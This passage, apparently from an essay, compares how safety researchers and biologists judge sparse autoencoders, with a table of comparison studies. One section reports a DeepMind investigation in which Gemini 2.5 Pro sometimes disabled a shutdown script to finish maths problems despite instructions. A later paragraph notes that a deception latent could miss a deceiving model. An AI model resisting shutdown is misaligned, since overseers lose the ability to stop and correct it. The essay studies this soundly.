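The fields also value discoveries differently. Google DeepMind argues that most facts about today's models have little direct use for safety, because the models that matter will be different, and that a finding is mainly useful for showing that a method works. When the team discovered latents for names that a model recognises, it thought the work mattered more as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration than for what it revealed about invented facts. A safety researcher who finds something with an SAE therefore still has to ask whether another method would have found it too.

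Biologists have less of that problem. If a latent leads to a real binding site, the site is still there when a better protein model comes out, and it doesn't matter whether another method could have found it. The same is true of a labelling error in an image collection or a phrase that chatbots pick up from their training data. Lower expectations explain why people kept using SAEs, but not how much they gained. So far, biologists have confirmed only a few finds that came from latents, and the best-documented ones were already in another database.

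Differences in cost also help explain why the fields diverged. DeepMind's decision was a judgement about return on effort. A modest benefit may not justify building a collection of autoencoders as large as Gemma Scope 2, but it can easily justify the $1.29 it cost to generate hypotheses from congressional speeches. The safety researchers and the social scientists could therefore both have been right.

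### Models that can explain themselves in words

People who study language models can question the model or read what it writes, an alternative that biologists lack. Google DeepMind describes an investigation in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems in a computer terminal, learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

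The researchers had planned to use whatever method worked. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. This answered their question, so they never needed to look at the activations.

A protein model outputs probabilities for amino acids, and a gene-activity model outputs vectors that represent cells and predictions about genes. Neither produces written reasoning, so researchers who want to know what such a model has learned have to use its activations or design indirect tests. SAEs therefore have fewer alternatives, which probably contributes to biologists' interest in them.

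This explanation can't account for the whole difference, because DeepMind's decision relied heavily on linear probes, which work on any network. Biologists have labelled proteins and could train probes for binding sites as easily as safety researchers train them for harmful requests. It also doesn't explain why people who analyse text adopted SAEs, since they use capable language models at several steps. They adopted SAEs partly because having a language model read everything is so expensive.

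### Who compared SAEs with a simpler method?

Adopters could also have kept finding SAEs useful because their tests were easier. Ten of their main studies give some idea of how far this is true. The last column shows whether the researchers gave a simple method the same activations or embeddings as the SAE.

| Study | Compared with | How the SAE did | Simple method on the same activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
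| Choi and Lim, biases in images | Three bias-finding methods | Ahead or level | Not in the main tests |
| Cywiński and Deja, removing concepts | Nine unlearning methods | First on styles, second on objects | No |
| Simon and Zou, protein annotations | Single neurons | Far ahead | Neurons only |
| Kendiukhov, gene activity | First 50 SVD axes | Found mostly different directions | Partly |
| Hu and colleagues, enzyme classes | BLASTp | Ahead overall | No |
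| Jiang and colleagues, comparing texts | Language models that read the texts | Ahead for many models, about level for two | No |
| Adams and colleagues, protein properties | Linear probe | About level | Yes |
| Tsui and colleagues, protein function | Probe on raw activations | Slightly ahead | Yes |
| Movva and colleagues, hypotheses | Three other generators, and naming embedding entries directly | Ahead on significant hypotheses | Yes |
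| Goodfire, personal data | Probes, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa | Ahead of the probes except in English, level with or behind DeBERTa | Yes |

Eight of the ten studies compared the SAE with a serious baseline, usually a tool that people in the field would otherwise use. Beating BLASTp is a sensible goal for someone who wants to classify enzymes, but it doesn't show that the SAE contributed to the result. Only four studies included a comparison that could show whether it did.

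In those four, the SAE matched or beat the simple method. SAEs did worse in two studies designed to evaluate them. Klotz and colleagues found that latents performed much worse than linear probes on labelled images, and the prophage benchmark LAMBDA found that a single DNA latent performed worse than a trained classifier. One reason may be that these two studies allowed only one to three latents per concept, while Adams and colleagues let their probe use all of them. Limiting the latents tests whether the SAE has isolated the concept, which is what people usually claim it does.

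The four results that favour the SAE also come from unusual conditions, including very few labels and a shift from invented to real messages. They aren't evidence that the SAE would have beaten a probe in all six of the other studies if those studies had included one. So missing comparisons explain a substantial part of the divergence, especially over claims that latents are good detectors.

At first, safety researchers were no stricter than the other fields, as some safety researchers later complained. The other fields' work in 2025 looks much like language-model research in 2023 and 2024, when naming latents and outperforming single neurons still seemed impressive. On this view, the fields differ less in their standards than in how long they have used SAEs.

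### Goals, deadlines and crowded subjects

The December post is unusually explicit about the beliefs behind it. Google DeepMind's main priority is a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The team wants its research to pay off within about ten years. It also thinks AGI is likely enough within two to five years that it gives extra weight to work that would be useful by then, partly because today's models are better stand-ins for systems that arrive soon than for systems that arrive later.

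Somebody who held these beliefs would have little patience for a method that might mature in 2040, but a biologist trying to understand proteins has no such deadline. According to the post, people who are confident AGI is a long way off won't share some of the team's urgency.

But urgency doesn't explain the low opinion of SAEs. The team says it would take roughly the same approach with other goals, because research progresses faster when it is frequently tested against reality, even over long periods. It also recommends such tests to people who only want to understand networks scientifically. Anthropic's safety researchers were also working on near-term risks, and they kept using SAEs in audits. Researchers with a short deadline have a reason to choose methods that work now, but they can still disagree about which methods do.

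The post's advice to look for neglected subjects may explain more. The team says useful results are easier to find there, and that it is much easier to have a large impact on the study of reasoning models than on SAEs. By 2025 many people had spent a year and a half improving SAEs for language models, but hardly anyone had trained one on a protein model before late 2024, or on a general forecasting model before 2026. The same advice could therefore lead an interpretability researcher to leave SAEs and a biologist to try them, even if both agreed on how good SAEs are. Nobody has shown that adopters reasoned this way.

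### Publication dates and replies to the critics

Some researchers in other fields published their work on sparse autoencoders before DeepMind announced its decision, so they were not continuing in spite of it. Simon and Zou's preprint on protein models appeared in November 2024, before the large tests of probing and steering. Cywiński and Deja released their work on image generators in January 2025, and Adams and colleagues released theirs on proteins in February. Smith and colleagues already mentioned image unlearning and hypothesis generation as "signs of life" in their March post.

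Publication lag can't explain work from 2026, because anyone who started an SAE project that spring had already had a year to read the March 2025 post. A few later papers show how researchers who knew about the negative results responded to them.

Peng and colleagues accepted the results and argued that they didn't apply to discovery. All five had developed HypotheSAEs, so they were defending their own line of work. Jørgensen and Hansen answered AxBench by repeating its steering test with better labels.

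Cassano took the results as a warning about image models. The paper cites AxBench and two other studies of language models. One of the other two found that changing latents to make a model refuse harmful requests also damaged its performance on unrelated tasks, whichever latents the researchers chose. The other found that useful steering may need negative latent values, which an ordinary SAE never produces.

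These papers show that the negative results reached at least some people outside the large AI companies and sometimes changed what they did, but they can't show how common that is. Finding out would require counting how many later papers in vision and biology cite the probing and steering results, and how many added a linear probe because of them.

### Were safety researchers more self-critical?

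Interpretability researchers may also worry about their methods more than other AI researchers do. They published a lot of criticism of SAEs. They tested SAEs on random networks and with different random seeds, audited their own benchmarks, and said publicly that they were disappointed by a method they had worked on for a year. A field with that habit could abandon a tool that another field would keep using, even if it worked equally well in both.

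The evidence for this is mostly impressionistic. The same researchers had embraced SAEs in 2023 and 2024 because of appealing examples, so they weren't consistently sceptical. Some adopters also criticised SAEs. Cassano helped develop SAEmnesia, an SAE method for removing concepts, before showing that such methods damage pictures. Kendiukhov set a threshold for finding gene regulation in his latents and reported that they fell far short of it.

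Safety researchers have a particular reason to be strict. A false hypothesis about headlines that came from a latent will probably fail when tested on new headlines. But if a latent for deception stays inactive while a model deceives people, researchers may be reassured and have no other test that would reveal the mistake. This difference in the consequences of errors could lead safety researchers to scrutinize latents more even if they are no stricter by temperament, but nobody has measured how much of the scrutiny it explains.
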